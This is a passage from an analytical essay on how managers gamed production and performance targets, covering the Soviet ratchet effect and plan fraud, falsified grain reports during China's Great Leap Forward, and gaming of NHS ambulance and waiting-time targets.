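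Managers put a lot of effort into bargaining over their targets. They complained that the plan was impossible and hid how much their factories could produce. To make their complaints believable, they sometimes deliberately produced less than they could, giving up a bonus to gain a reputation for low capacity. When output fell short, planners had little way to tell whether the cause was low effort, low capacity, bad luck or their own mistakes. A manager who took this too far would lose credibility and might be punished, so managers usually produced only a little less than they could.

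### The ratchet effect

Planners set each year's target partly by adding to the previous year's results, so managers had a lasting reason to hold back production. This is known as the ratchet effect because targets rise easily and seldom fall. Bevan and Hood quote Nove's remark that a wise director fulfills the plan by 105 percent "but never 125 per cent".

The American economist Martin Weitzman worked out the size of this effect in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version, a factory has a target *q*, produces *y*, and earns a bonus of *b* for each unit above the target. Next year's target goes up by a fraction λ of this year's overfulfillment:

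next year's target = q + λ(y − q)

One more unit this year earns the manager *b*. It also raises next year's target by λ, so the same output next year earns λ*b* less. Overfulfillment next year is then smaller by λ, which makes the following target rise by less. The effect on the target therefore shrinks each year, from λ to λ(1 − λ), then to λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If the manager discounts future income at a rate of *r* a year, the value of the extra unit is:

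b − λb/(1 + r) − λ(1 − λ)b/(1 + r)² − … = b/(1 + λ/r)

If the bonus rate b is 10, λ is 0.5 and the discount rate r is 0.1, a manager who produces an extra unit earns 10 this year but loses 5 next year, 2.5 the year after, 1.25 the year after that, and so on. These losses add up to 10, so a manager who cared equally about every year would gain nothing. Discounting reduces the losses to 8.33 in today's terms, which makes the extra unit worth 1.67 to the manager, one-sixth of the official bonus.

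To restore an incentive of 10, the planners would have to raise the bonus to 60, or stop the target from responding to results. They could also move managers around. A manager who expects to leave soon cares less about future targets, and with r = 0.5 the extra unit is worth 5. But that manager also has less reason to look after the machines.

Planners could not easily prevent gaming by giving every factory the same target. Bevan and Hood point out that a uniform target reduces the ratchet effect but strengthens the threshold effect, since good factories can let their results fall to the common standard. Targets based on each factory's past results strengthen the ratchet effect instead.

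In Weitzman's model, the manager knows in advance how the target will respond, and the planner sticks to that rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that planners usually made no such commitment. Their model has two periods and a planner who does not know whether a factory is efficient. In the first period, an efficient factory can earn a surplus because the terms have to be generous enough to keep an inefficient one running. If its results reveal that it is efficient, the planner will tighten the terms in the second period and take the surplus away. The efficient factory may therefore prefer to produce as little as an inefficient one would.

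To get a factory to reveal how efficient it is, a planner should, under most of the conditions examined, offer a higher first-period bonus than if there were no second period. In some cases the planner does best to set terms so tough that an inefficient factory produces nothing at first, even though its output would have been worth having. A believable promise not to use the information would avoid some of the extra bonuses and lost output, but such a promise is hard to believe when the planner's own superiors want more output.

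The ratchet effect also occurs under capitalism. American factory workers on piece rates have sometimes held back for fear that the company would cut the rate after a good week. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reproduced the problem in an experiment. It found substantial ratchet effects without labor market competition and almost none with it, whether conditions favored the firms or the workers. An employer who demands too much of a productive worker may lose that worker to a rival. A Soviet factory had no rival planning commission to turn to, which may help explain why the effect was so persistent there, though a laboratory game is only loosely comparable to an economy.

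### A bonus for honest forecasts

Weitzman argues in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that planners needed targets, rather than just a payment for each unit, because planning exists to coordinate factories that depend on one another. A shortage of one part can stop production elsewhere, and an unexpected surplus is almost worthless, so planners need to know in advance roughly what each factory will make.

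In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus scheme meant to get factories to tell them. The planners proposed a tentative target and a bonus fund for meeting it. The factory could then choose a higher or lower target of its own. Three rates determined the final bonus:

- For each unit that the factory added to the tentative target, its planned bonus rose by β.
- For each unit that it produced above its own target, it received α, which was smaller than β.
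- For each unit that it fell short of its own target, it lost γ, which was larger than β.

The official instructions required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it. Suppose the tentative target is 100 units with a bonus of 100, and α = 7, β = 10 and γ = 13. The factory knows it will produce 110.

| Target the factory chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment for producing 110 | Final bonus |
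|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | +70 | 170 |
| 110 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 300 | −130 | 170 |

A factory that knows how much it will produce does best by naming that figure. If it is unsure, it should raise its target until the chance of meeting it falls to (γ − β)/(γ − α). Raising the target by one unit adds β to the planned bonus, but later costs α if the factory meets the target and γ if it does not. The factory breaks even when the expected cost equals β, which gives the formula. With the rates above, the chance is 3/6, or even odds.

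The planners could change the rates to suit the product. Weitzman suggested a heavy penalty for falling short in basic materials, where a shortage would disrupt many other factories. That would make factories choose cautious targets they would usually meet. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed how to set the rates.

The scheme rewards an accurate forecast of what the factory *will* produce, which may be less than it *can* produce. A factory that names its true output earns β for each unit above the tentative target. If planners add a fraction λ of that excess to the next tentative target, β is worth only β/(1 + λ/r), as with the old bonus. With β = 10, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, it is again worth 1.67. A factory able to make 110 units might therefore promise and deliver 101, and the planners would have an accurate forecast without knowing that the factory could make nine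 more.

The reformers had foreseen part of this, and intended to fix the targets and rates for each year at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought the longer delay would make the problem much less acute. But if planners based the next five years' targets on the last year of the current plan, an extra unit in that year would earn 10 but raise the target by 0.5 in each of the next five. At a discount rate of 0.1, the lost bonuses would be worth about 19, so a factory would gain by producing less in the final year. The delay would help only if managers believed the planners would leave the figures alone, and officials had sometimes adjusted bonus rules in the past to even out payments between factories.

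Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Snowberger's 1977 comment, also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods, in which the planners adjust the tentative target after seeing the first result. Freixas and colleagues concluded that firms might hide their capacity under either the old scheme or the new one. Grigoriadis goes further, saying in university lecture notes that the scheme did not work in practice because of the ratchet effect. The theory makes that plausible, but the ratchet effect is hard to separate from simpler causes. Weitzman had already seen reports that some factories did not understand the scheme and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it.

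### What the planners knew

Archival records show that planners knew about at least some of the managers' deception. By 1933 surveys by officials had found many arbitrary differences in how factories set their "unchanged" prices, and the statistical office wrote to ministries repeatedly about prices that broke the rules. The government ordered a reform that year. By 1935 the planners had taken over approval of the price lists and set up a commission to check the prices of new products.

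Harrison shows that the reform had some success. Officials ruled that the new price lists should not normally change the value of a ministry's total output by more than 1 percent, so a ministry that wanted higher prices for some goods had to accept lower prices for others. In samples of identical products from before and after the reform, he found no significant upward drift in prices. But the rule also spared the government from correcting growth figures it had already published. Officials resisted moving to a more recent base year for a similar reason. They wanted accurate figures to control the factories, but they also wanted to keep the impressive totals that inaccurate figures had produced.

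The Politburo also expected gaming. According to Harrison and Kim, Stalin and his colleagues assumed that builders would respond to a larger investment budget by raising their costs, and at times they limited the budget for that reason. The leaders could be confident that factories in general were hiding capacity, but they didn't know whether a given factory could make 5 percent more or 25 percent more. Raising everyone's target would draw out some of the hidden capacity, but it would also penalize honest managers who had none and give them a good reason to hide some the next time.

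### Why the system lasted

Despite these distortions, the Soviet Union industrialized. Official figures show national income growing more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950, which most Western observers thought exaggerated. Output measured in physical units, which price manipulation cannot inflate, also rose, about sixfold for steel and 18-fold for electric power. Even the CIA's lower estimates show machinery output growing by 5.6 percent a year from 1951 to 1987. Harrison and Kim conclude that after a very bad start in the 1930s and 1940s, the economy provided full employment and rising living standards. Bevan and Hood note that the basic system of targets survived for some 60 years.

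This growth does not prove that the targets worked well. The state was investing a much larger share of the country's resources than before, which it achieved through famine and forced labor as well as planning, and other countries industrialized without production quotas. But the record suggests that gaming did not make the targets useless, since a factory that made its steel too thick was still making steel.

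Harrison argues that the planners did not need to stop gaming, as long as they made every form of it increasingly burdensome. A manager who held back output lost bonuses and eventually aroused suspicion. A manager who wanted to inflate the price of a new product first had to develop one, or convincingly pretend to. At some point, further gaming took more trouble than further production, so the manager produced more. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the planners kept *k*, the difficulty of gaming, high enough for a strong incentive to be worthwhile.

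Harrison and Kim argue that this balance depended on demanding targets. In the mid-1970s the planners eased them, partly because they believed managers under less pressure would use resources more efficiently and make better products. Growth then slowed, and Harrison and Kim argue that managers who could meet the plan more easily had less need to spend illicit money on their factories and kept more of it for themselves. The timing fits, but the planners eased the targets partly because investment was already yielding less, so the slowdown may have had other causes. The pressure of a plan is also hard to measure. The share of factories that missed their targets is no guide, because a tougher plan led more managers to hide their shortfalls.

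Managers could easily falsify output figures by writing down a different number, but they risked harsh punishment and had to keep other people quiet. A factory that reported goods it had not made would soon hear from the customers waiting for them.

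## False reports in planned economies and who protected them

Soviet customers often kept quiet about goods that never arrived. In an example from Harrison's *pripiski (plan fraud)* (2016), a steelworks has a plan of 100 tons, makes 70 and reports 100. Russians called the 30 invented tons *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The state purchaser and the factories waiting for the steel are left 30 tons short. Any of them could expose the steelworks, so its director has to win them over or frighten them.

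Because state plans had the force of law, pripiski were crimes. Émigrés told Western researchers that small falsifications were everywhere and large ones rare. One former ministry official said that serious people did not falsify reports, because "Everyone is checking up all the time." But in 1989 a Soviet statistical official called pripiski "a system", and said that courts seldom punished them and that enforcement was weaker for more important suspects. Harrison's *Forging Success* examines court and party records that support much of the statistical official's account.

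### The court and party files

In July 1946 the Soviet government issued a secret decree against pripiski, in which it complained that prosecutors and courts were too lenient. Courts around the country held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months. Most offenders went to prison, and four received death sentences. The republics' justice ministries sent Moscow brief summaries of 59 of the trials, which make up Harrison's first dataset. The summaries cover about three-quarters of the trials in the smaller republics but only a quarter of the 121 in Russia, probably the more serious or complicated ones.

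The second dataset comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party, and a court could not try them until the party had expelled them. In the late 1950s the commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year and investigated about 1,000. Yet its files for 1943 to 1962 contain only 101 complaints of plan fraud, 88 of which investigators considered substantiated. How the commission chose these cases is unknown, and a few cases it described to a party congress in 1961 are missing from the files.

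The average fraud came to 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, where the median was about 16 percent. Only 10 trials and 29 investigations left enough information to calculate this, and both sets of files probably overrepresent large cases, so the size of a typical false report remains unknown. Still, the cases show that managers sometimes tried the large frauds that émigrés thought too dangerous, and often kept them going for months. The party cases lasted seven to eight months on average.

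Smaller lies almost certainly outnumbered these, but we can only guess by how much. Harrison uses a ratio from surveys of scientists, in which 2 percent admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent to lesser malpractice. From this, he calculates that the Soviet files might record about one minor falsification in a thousand. Soviet managers worked under very different pressures from scientists, so the exact figure means little.

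Managers who lied about their output seldom claimed much more than the plan required. In 16 party cases that give the claimed output as a percentage of the plan, the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9 percent. This fits the ratchet effect, since claiming a large surplus would have raised the next year's target.

### Four ways to cover a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party cases by how managers made up the shortfall and who had to keep quiet about it.

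In *self-insurance*, a manager used hidden machines, workers or land. The output was real, but the enterprise looked more productive than it was. In 1958, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared fields to overstate its yields. If a farm declares 1,000 hectares, secretly plants another 200 and harvests 2,400 tons, its true yield is 2 tons per hectare, but it can report 2.4. A manager could do this without help from outsiders. It may usually have worked, since the party files contain only five cases, and all came to light because insiders complained about something else, such as corruption or nepotism.

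In *coinsurance*, a manager reported unfinished goods as finished, and the buyer signed for them and waited. On August 31, 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, a center of war production in the Urals, reported that it had fulfilled its August plan. It met the plan on September 15. On the last day of September, it still had 44 percent of that month's plan left to produce. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up by October 5. The factory reported 100.3 percent for September on October 2 and finished the work on October 15. Between those two dates, the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which probably exposed the scheme.

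These dates suggest that the factory was working at about the planned rate, since it produced all of September's planned output in the month from September 15 to October 15. It was two weeks behind, and each false report concealed that same delay. A buyer can tolerate this delay as long as it doesn't grow. If a late delivery or a higher target lengthens it, the buyer's own plan is in danger.

A manager too far behind target to catch up might commit *simple fraud*, most often by passing off inferior goods as good ones. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, running water or heating, and in some cases roofs. The leaders had done the same in earlier years, and had shared a bonus of a million rubles for 1959. Repairing the housing added in 1958 cost 16 million rubles. Residents' protests got the scandal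 into the press, but the provincial party defended the people responsible. In another case, a transport depot invented journeys for its drivers.

The largest frauds were *joint ventures*, in which seller and buyer planned the deception together. Nearly all took place in the countryside, and they came in two main forms. In one, the carousel, the state counted the same goods twice. The Krasnyi Kholm district, northwest of Moscow, had to supply 38.4 tons of dairy products in 1958 and was running short in December. Local officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state as their own, for less than they had paid. They collected only about a ton and a half this way, and their purchases left less for shoppers in the towns.

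| Type | Party cases | Share in agriculture | Average size, as share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | 5 | 20% | 3% (1 case) |
| Coinsurance | 21 | 0% | 7% (12 cases) |
| Simple fraud | 15 | 20% | 17% (4 cases) |
| Joint ventures | 23 | 96% | 18% (9 cases) |

The last column adjusts for how long each fraud lasted, so falsifying 20 percent of the plan for six months counts as 10 percent of a year's plan. Another 31 cases had too little detail to classify, and a few involved more than one type. The sizes are based on so few cases that only the broad increase from the first two types to the last two deserves much attention.

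### Two thousand tons of potatoes

The other form of joint venture was the buy-back, which could involve no goods. In 1960 the western provinces of Ukraine had to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. By November 1 they were 147,000 tons short. The Ukrainian government let farms count potatoes as delivered if they signed a certificate promising to store them and ship them in the spring.

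On November 12, leaders of the Ovruch district met the managers of its collective farms and issued receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes. The state procurement office paid the farms the official buying price of 340 rubles a ton. Under the agreement, if the farms didn't deliver the potatoes, they would have to buy them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms had no potatoes to ship in the spring, so they paid.

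| | Farms (rubles) | Procurement office (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Office pays for 2,000 tons at 340 | +680,000 | −680,000 |
| Farms "buy back" 2,000 tons at 700 | −1,400,000 | +1,400,000 |
| Result | −720,000 | +720,000 |

On paper, the farms had now sold 2,000 tons of potatoes to the state, and the procurement office had bought and resold them at the normal margin. Both had met the plan, although no potatoes had moved. The farms had in effect paid 360 rubles for each ton they pretended to deliver, while people in eastern Ukraine went short of food. Party investigators found similar schemes for milk and butter elsewhere in the province.

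A planner who looked beyond the delivery figures could have found signs of trouble. Farms in a buy-back lost money and could not pay their workers. Shops appeared to be selling plenty of food while townspeople had little to eat and held cash they could not spend. But at each level, the officials best placed to put these facts together had little reason to do so, because they also needed the plan to succeed.

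### Why buyers and party leaders went along

A buyer who reported a missing delivery might get the supplier into trouble, but would still depend on that supplier next month. Harrison explains that because shortages were chronic, buyers needed sellers' goodwill and feared even worse treatment if they complained. They also often could not prove that goods were substandard. Buyers in a joint venture had a stronger reason to cooperate, because the fictional goods counted toward their own plans too.

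Local party leaders supervised factory managers, but their own superiors judged them by those managers' results. Suppose a provincial secretary oversees ten factories of equal size, each reporting 100 percent of plan. If he reveals that one made only 70 percent, his province falls to 97 percent and he misses his own target. He also has to explain why he did not notice earlier. He is better off giving the factory a few weeks to catch up, as the secretary in Cheliabinsk did. The minister above the factory had similar reasons to accept good news. More layers of supervision therefore did little to improve the reports, because an honest correction at the bottom would have lowered the score at every level.

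Stalin had tried to avoid this problem by giving certain bodies, including the statistical office, the police and the party's control commission, the job of telling him the truth. The commission uncovered frauds but rarely did much about them. Four out of five party cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the punishment and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method used.

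This leniency made some sense because experienced managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned from the purges of the 1930s how damaging it was to destroy them. Investigators also struggled to tell loyal rule-breakers from selfish ones. If the plan itself was impossible, prosecuting a manager for missing it could have drawn attention to the planners' mistake. But a manager who expected only a reprimand for lying, and stood to lose a large bonus for telling the truth, had good reason to lie.

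Ordinary employees could also expose fraud and often had plenty of evidence. According to Nicholas Lampert's research, cited by Harrison, Soviet whistleblowers gained little and risked a lot. They usually complained about colleagues or immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before a distant authority answered the complaint. In 1947 the government made it a crime to withhold information about some thefts of state property, which suggests that few people had been volunteering it.

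Courts were much harsher when the leadership demanded trials. In the 1946–47 campaign, they punished collusion in particular. Allowing for the size of the fraud and the distance from Moscow, Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the longest. Even then, people near Moscow seem to have been better protected. The fifth of the population living nearest the city accounted for half the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. Managers there may have had useful connections, or may have run enterprises that the regime valued more. The investigation and trial files cover different periods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

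### How many people can keep a secret

A false delivery report needs support from several people, because a director and an accountant acting alone have nobody to vouch for them at the buyer's office or in the local party. But each additional person might talk. If each member has an independent 5 percent chance of giving the scheme away, four people will keep the secret 81 percent of the time, and 12 people 54 percent of the time. In the largest party case, 76 officials knew about the fraud. At the same odds, a group that size would keep the secret 2 percent of the time.

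Harrison therefore expected moderате-sized rings to be the best at hiding, and looked for a gap in the records at that size. Of the 59 trials, 37 had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had six to 12. He infers that rings of three to five people were escaping detection.

The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The three counts add up to 48 trials, which leaves 11 unaccounted for, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. In the party files, 34 cases involved three to five people, nearly as many as the 39 that involved one or two. The shortage there appears only against a smooth statistical curve, which tends to fit such small whole numbers badly. Prosecutors may also have charged only the one or two leading members of a larger ring, in which case the number of people in a trial would reflect the prosecutors' choices as well as the ring's ability to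 hide.

### Did managers cheat equally every year?

Western economists who used Soviet figures to estimate growth had to decide what to do about pripiski. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed a convenient answer, which became known as the law of "equal cheating". He saw no reason to think that managers falsified more in one year than in another. If reports are 5 percent too high every year, the reported level of output is wrong but its growth rate is correct. The assumption matters because a change in the amount of cheating looks like a change in growth. In this example, true output grows by 10 percent a year while cheating rises for a year and then falls back.

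| Year | True output | Cheating | Reported output | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 105 | |
| 2 | 110 | 10% | 121 | 15% |
| 3 | 121 | 5% | 127 | 5% |

Reported output and true output both rise by 21 percent over the two years, but an economist with only the reported figures would see a boom followed by a slump.

The economists Gregory Grossman, in 1960, and Stephen Shenfield, in 1983, doubted the law and suggested that managers might cheat more when targets were harder to meet. The party investigations support their view. The number of frauds peaked during the war, again in 1952, and most sharply in 1960, and fell to almost nothing after each peak. The methods also changed, from coinsurance in nearly all the wartime cases to mostly joint ventures in the last wave.

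Harrison argues that the rise in recorded crime was not simply the result of the authorities looking harder. A crackdown should bring in many small cases that investigators would once have ignored, which would lower the average loss per case. Instead, each extra case in a year went with an increase of more than 10 percent in the average loss. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had given too little attention to warnings about fraud in agriculture.

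The 1960 peak may still be partly due to detection. Harrison dates each fraud by when it happened rather than when someone reported it, and a scandal over false meat deliveries broke in January 1961. People who read about it had a new reason to complain about what their own farms and officials had done the year before, especially large rural schemes like those in the news. With fewer than five cases a year on average, a few dozen letters could create an apparent wave. The change from one kind of fraud to another is harder to explain this way, so cheating itself probably did vary, though by an unknown amount.

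Nove's assumption seems safer for long periods than for single years. A factory that counts next month's output early has to leave it out of next month's report, and officials were supposed to correct the figures when they discovered a large fraud. Harrison concludes that pripiski are unlikely to have distorted the Soviet Union's long-run growth rate by much but may have distorted the figures for particular years, especially around 1960.

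### Meat in Riazan and cotton in Uzbekistan

At the end of 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign for the Soviet Union to match the United States in meat consumption per person by 1965. This meant raising annual deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Riazan, a rural province southeast of Moscow, made one of the boldest promises. A member of the leadership later said that Larionov had offered to fulfill a three-year plan in one year. Khrushchev praised him publicly, and other provinces made ambitious promises too.

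According to the encyclopedia article *Ryazan miracle*, Riazan reported in December 1959 that it had delivered 150,000 tons of meat, three times as much as the year before. Larionov received the title of Hero of Socialist Labor, and the province promised 180,000 tons for 1960. To reach the 1959 figure, farms had slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials had also bought meat from neighboring provinces with money meant for farm tools and construction. They counted some deliveries more than once as the meat circulated between provinces, and counted future deliveries as already made. In 1960 the province's meat production fell to 30,000 tons.

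A single province can meet its target with its neighbors' meat, but not when the neighbors are trying to do the same. Kometchikov's *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* describes similar trouble in the nearby province of Tula in 1959–60. As more provinces reported enormous deliveries and the shops stayed empty, the reports became impossible to believe. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders fell into disgrace, and a few went on trial. In May 1961 the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's opponents brought the affair up again when they removed him in October 1964. According to *Scandal in Riazan*, his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, told him it had been his fault.

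Harrison argues that once Khrushchev had accepted Larionov's impossible promise, cheating limited the damage. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, he would have destroyed even more of the herd and left consumers worse off in later years. This is probably right about the animals, but the false deliveries were expensive too. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk found that by October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Many could not pay their workers, who stopped coming. An honest report early in 1959 that the target was impossible would have avoided both kinds of damage, but Larionov would have had to give up his promise and Khrushchev his showpiece.

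A larger scandal began in Soviet Uzbekistan, whose economy depended on cotton. Sharaf Rashidov led the republic's Communist Party from 1959 until his death in 1983, and officials under him reported harvests that met Moscow's rising targets. Investigators from Moscow concluded in the 1980s that millions of tons of this cotton had never existed. Farms and processing plants had signed for it, and officials had used part of the state's payment to bribe the people who should have caught the fraud. A court convicted Brezhnev's son-in-law, a former deputy minister of the interior, of taking bribes. The investigators later faced accusations of forcing confessions, so their totals are uncertain.

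The rural joint ventures in Harrison's files seem to have mainly protected participants' careers and reputations, and those records contain no figures for private profit. In Uzbekistan, false deliveries also brought in cash, which officials could use to bribe people outside the republic, whose careers did not depend on its cotton, to keep quiet.

### Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

The deadliest false reports came from China, where local officials exaggerated the grain harvest and the state took grain based on their figures. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output rapidly. Officials competed to announce implausibly large harvests, a practice people called "launching satellites", and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated them. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates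 that official figures overstated the national grain harvest by 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

The harm came from the rule for setting quotas. Local officials had to buy 80 to 90 percent of a collective farm's surplus for the state, and they calculated the surplus from the reported harvest. Suppose a county grows 100,000 tons and needs 75,000 for food, seed and animals, leaving a surplus of 25,000. If the state takes 80 percent of that surplus, the county keeps 80,000 tons and nobody goes hungry.

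If the county's officials report 130,000 tons, the surplus on paper is 55,000 and the state's share is 44,000. The county keeps 56,000 tons, a quarter less than it needs. An exaggeration of a little over 6 percent would leave it with only what it needs. Real quotas did not follow the rule this exactly, but between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 percent while the harvest fell by 13 percent.

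When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations. They treated empty barns as evidence of theft rather than of a false report, because admitting that the grain had never existed would have incriminated them. According to He and Wu, Mao also had a reason not to look too closely, because the reported successes helped him silence colleagues who opposed the campaign. The figures also misled the government about its reserves. The encyclopedia article *Great Chinese Famine* says that Beijing expected state granaries to hold the equivalent of 25 million metric tons in 1960, but they held about 6 million.

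False reports were only one cause of the famine. The campaign's farming methods caused crop failures, and inflated quotas made the shortage worse. He and Wu cite an estimate by Kasahara and Li (2020) that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27 percent lower if the state had kept its 1957 procurement policy. Millions fewer people would have died, but there would still have been a severe famine.

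### Ambition or fear

Some provinces took far more grain than others, and economists have tried to explain the difference by what provincial leaders stood to gain. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain by impressing Mao, because promotion to full membership brought much greater status and privileges, while full members had little chance of rising further, to the Politburo. Kung and Chen found that the share of grain taken in excess was about 3 percent higher in the alternates' provinces, which they linked to about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They reported that political rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

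These numbers are no longer safe to rely on, because the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned in a 2023 *Expression of Concern* that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include misreported statistical models and wrongly compiled or calculated indicators. In 2011 the journal did not require authors to deposit their data, and Kung and Chen told the editors that the original data were unavailable. The editors referred readers to a 2014 critique by Yang, Xu and Tao, and to a later article by one of the original authors.

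That article, Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compares leaders ranked just above and just below the line between alternate and full membership. These leaders should be similar in most other respects, so a difference in the grain they took is more likely to come from the rank itself. Kung found that the gap between them was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members. The method is stronger, and the result supports the idea that ambition mattered. But there were few provincial leaders, and fewer still near the line, and the finding needs confirmation from researchers who had no part in the first study.

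Officials also had reason to be afraid. In 1957 and 1958, just before and during the start of the Great Leap, the party purged about half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticizing its grain policy. He and Wu collected figures from local histories for 1,389 counties, which had an average of 180 victims each. Counties with more victims later took more grain and suffered more deaths. They estimated that a county at the 75th percentile, with 226 victims, was 11 percentage points more likely to leave people with less than a subsistence ration than one at the 25th, with 55 victims, and that its annual death rate during the famine was 28 per thousand rather than 26.

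Zealous local leaders could have caused both the purge and the deaths. To test this, He and Wu looked separately at counties that had changed party secretaries between the purge and the famine, and those with more purge victims still had higher mortality. They also compared counties on either side of a front in the civil war of the 1940s. Those that came under Communist control later had more purge victims in 1957–58 and higher mortality in 1960. The two sides were similar on most of the characteristics they could measure, but may have differed in other ways that affected the famine.

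The evidence linking the purge to the false reports themselves is weaker. He and Wu counted announcements of record harvests in the *People's Daily*. A county with about 2.7 times as many victims was only 1.6 percentage points more likely to have such an announcement in a given year. The result is statistically significant by the usual standard when they count victims per thousand people, but not when they count total victims. The newspaper is also an imperfect record of false reporting in each county, because editors chose which boasts to print.

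## Hospital waiting-time targets

Hospitals cannot invent waiting times as freely as Chinese counties could invent harvest figures, because patients know roughly how long they waited. Researchers can compare the official figures with patient surveys and check whether faster treatment saved lives. Much of the evidence comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), a tax-funded system that had struggled with long waits for 40 years before the government imposed serious consequences for them in 2001.

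### England's star ratings

That year the government of Tony Blair began to publish annual star ratings for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Each trust received zero to three stars, depending on a few key targets and a longer list of other measures (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Waiting times dominated hospitals' ratings. The government publicly named trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Trusts with three stars won praise and more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood call the system, which lasted until 2005, "targets and terror".

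The ratings worked mainly through managers' reputations. An earlier reform had made hospitals compete for money, but ministers could not let a failing hospital close, because people nearby needed it. A bad rating put pressure on a hospital's managers without taking anything from its patients. Bevan and Hamblin cite an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers published a report on the quality of some hospitals, sent private reports to the managers of others, and gave the rest nothing. The hospitals in the public report made much greater efforts to improve. Their managers did not expect to lose patients because of the report, and later data showed that they had not.

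Reported waits in England fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. From April to June 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more people were using the departments. Winter is usually the hardest season, so using a spring quarter makes the later figure slightly lower, but not by enough to explain a drop this large. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

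Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and did not adopt star ratings, so they offer a comparison with England. In March 2003, almost none of the patients on England's waiting lists had officially been waiting more than 12 months to be admitted to hospital for planned treatment, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Waits in those three countries had not generally been improving.

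Ambulance response times allow a closer comparison, because all four countries had the same target. Crews were supposed to reach 75 percent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England set this target in 1996, but in 1999–2000 some of its ambulance trusts still managed only 40 percent. Once the target counted toward the star ratings, in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 percent. Bevan and Hamblin found that only England met the target, and that the other countries missed it by enough to have been publicly rated as failing under the English system.

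The countries also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But the same target had little effect in England before the ratings, and little effect elsewhere without them, so the target alone probably does not explain the improvement. The larger problem is that the ambulance and hospital trusts supplied the figures the government used to judge them.

### Ambulances at eight minutes

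English ambulance trusts showed the same threshold effect as Soviet factories. According to Bevan and Hood, the trusts aimed to meet the 75 percent target but not to exceed it.

Some trusts allegedly did so by moving ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. Suppose a trust receives 1,000 category A calls, 700 of them from a town. These invented figures show what moving the crews could do:

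| | Calls | Reached in time, crews spread out | Reached in time, crews in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 700 | 490 (70%) | 644 (92%) |
| Countryside | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 764 (76%) |

The trust now passes, and it really reaches 94 more people within eight minutes. A planner with no target might make the same choice. But an ambulance that arrives after nine minutes lowers the percentage as much as one that arrives after 40, so the trust could pass while some rural patients waited far longer than before.

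Other trusts changed their recorded response times. The Commission for Health Improvement, a government inspectorate, found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. If staff time calls honestly, the number of ambulances arriving in each successive minute should decline gradually after the busiest point. Some trusts' figures instead showed a spike at eight minutes and few arrivals just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times of between eight and nine minutes.

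Trusts also had some discretion over which calls counted and when to start the clock. The share of emergency calls they placed in category A ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50 percent. Part of that range could reflect honest disagreement, because the definition was unclear. Even so, some people in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that happened to fall into category A.

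### Emergency departments and waiting lists

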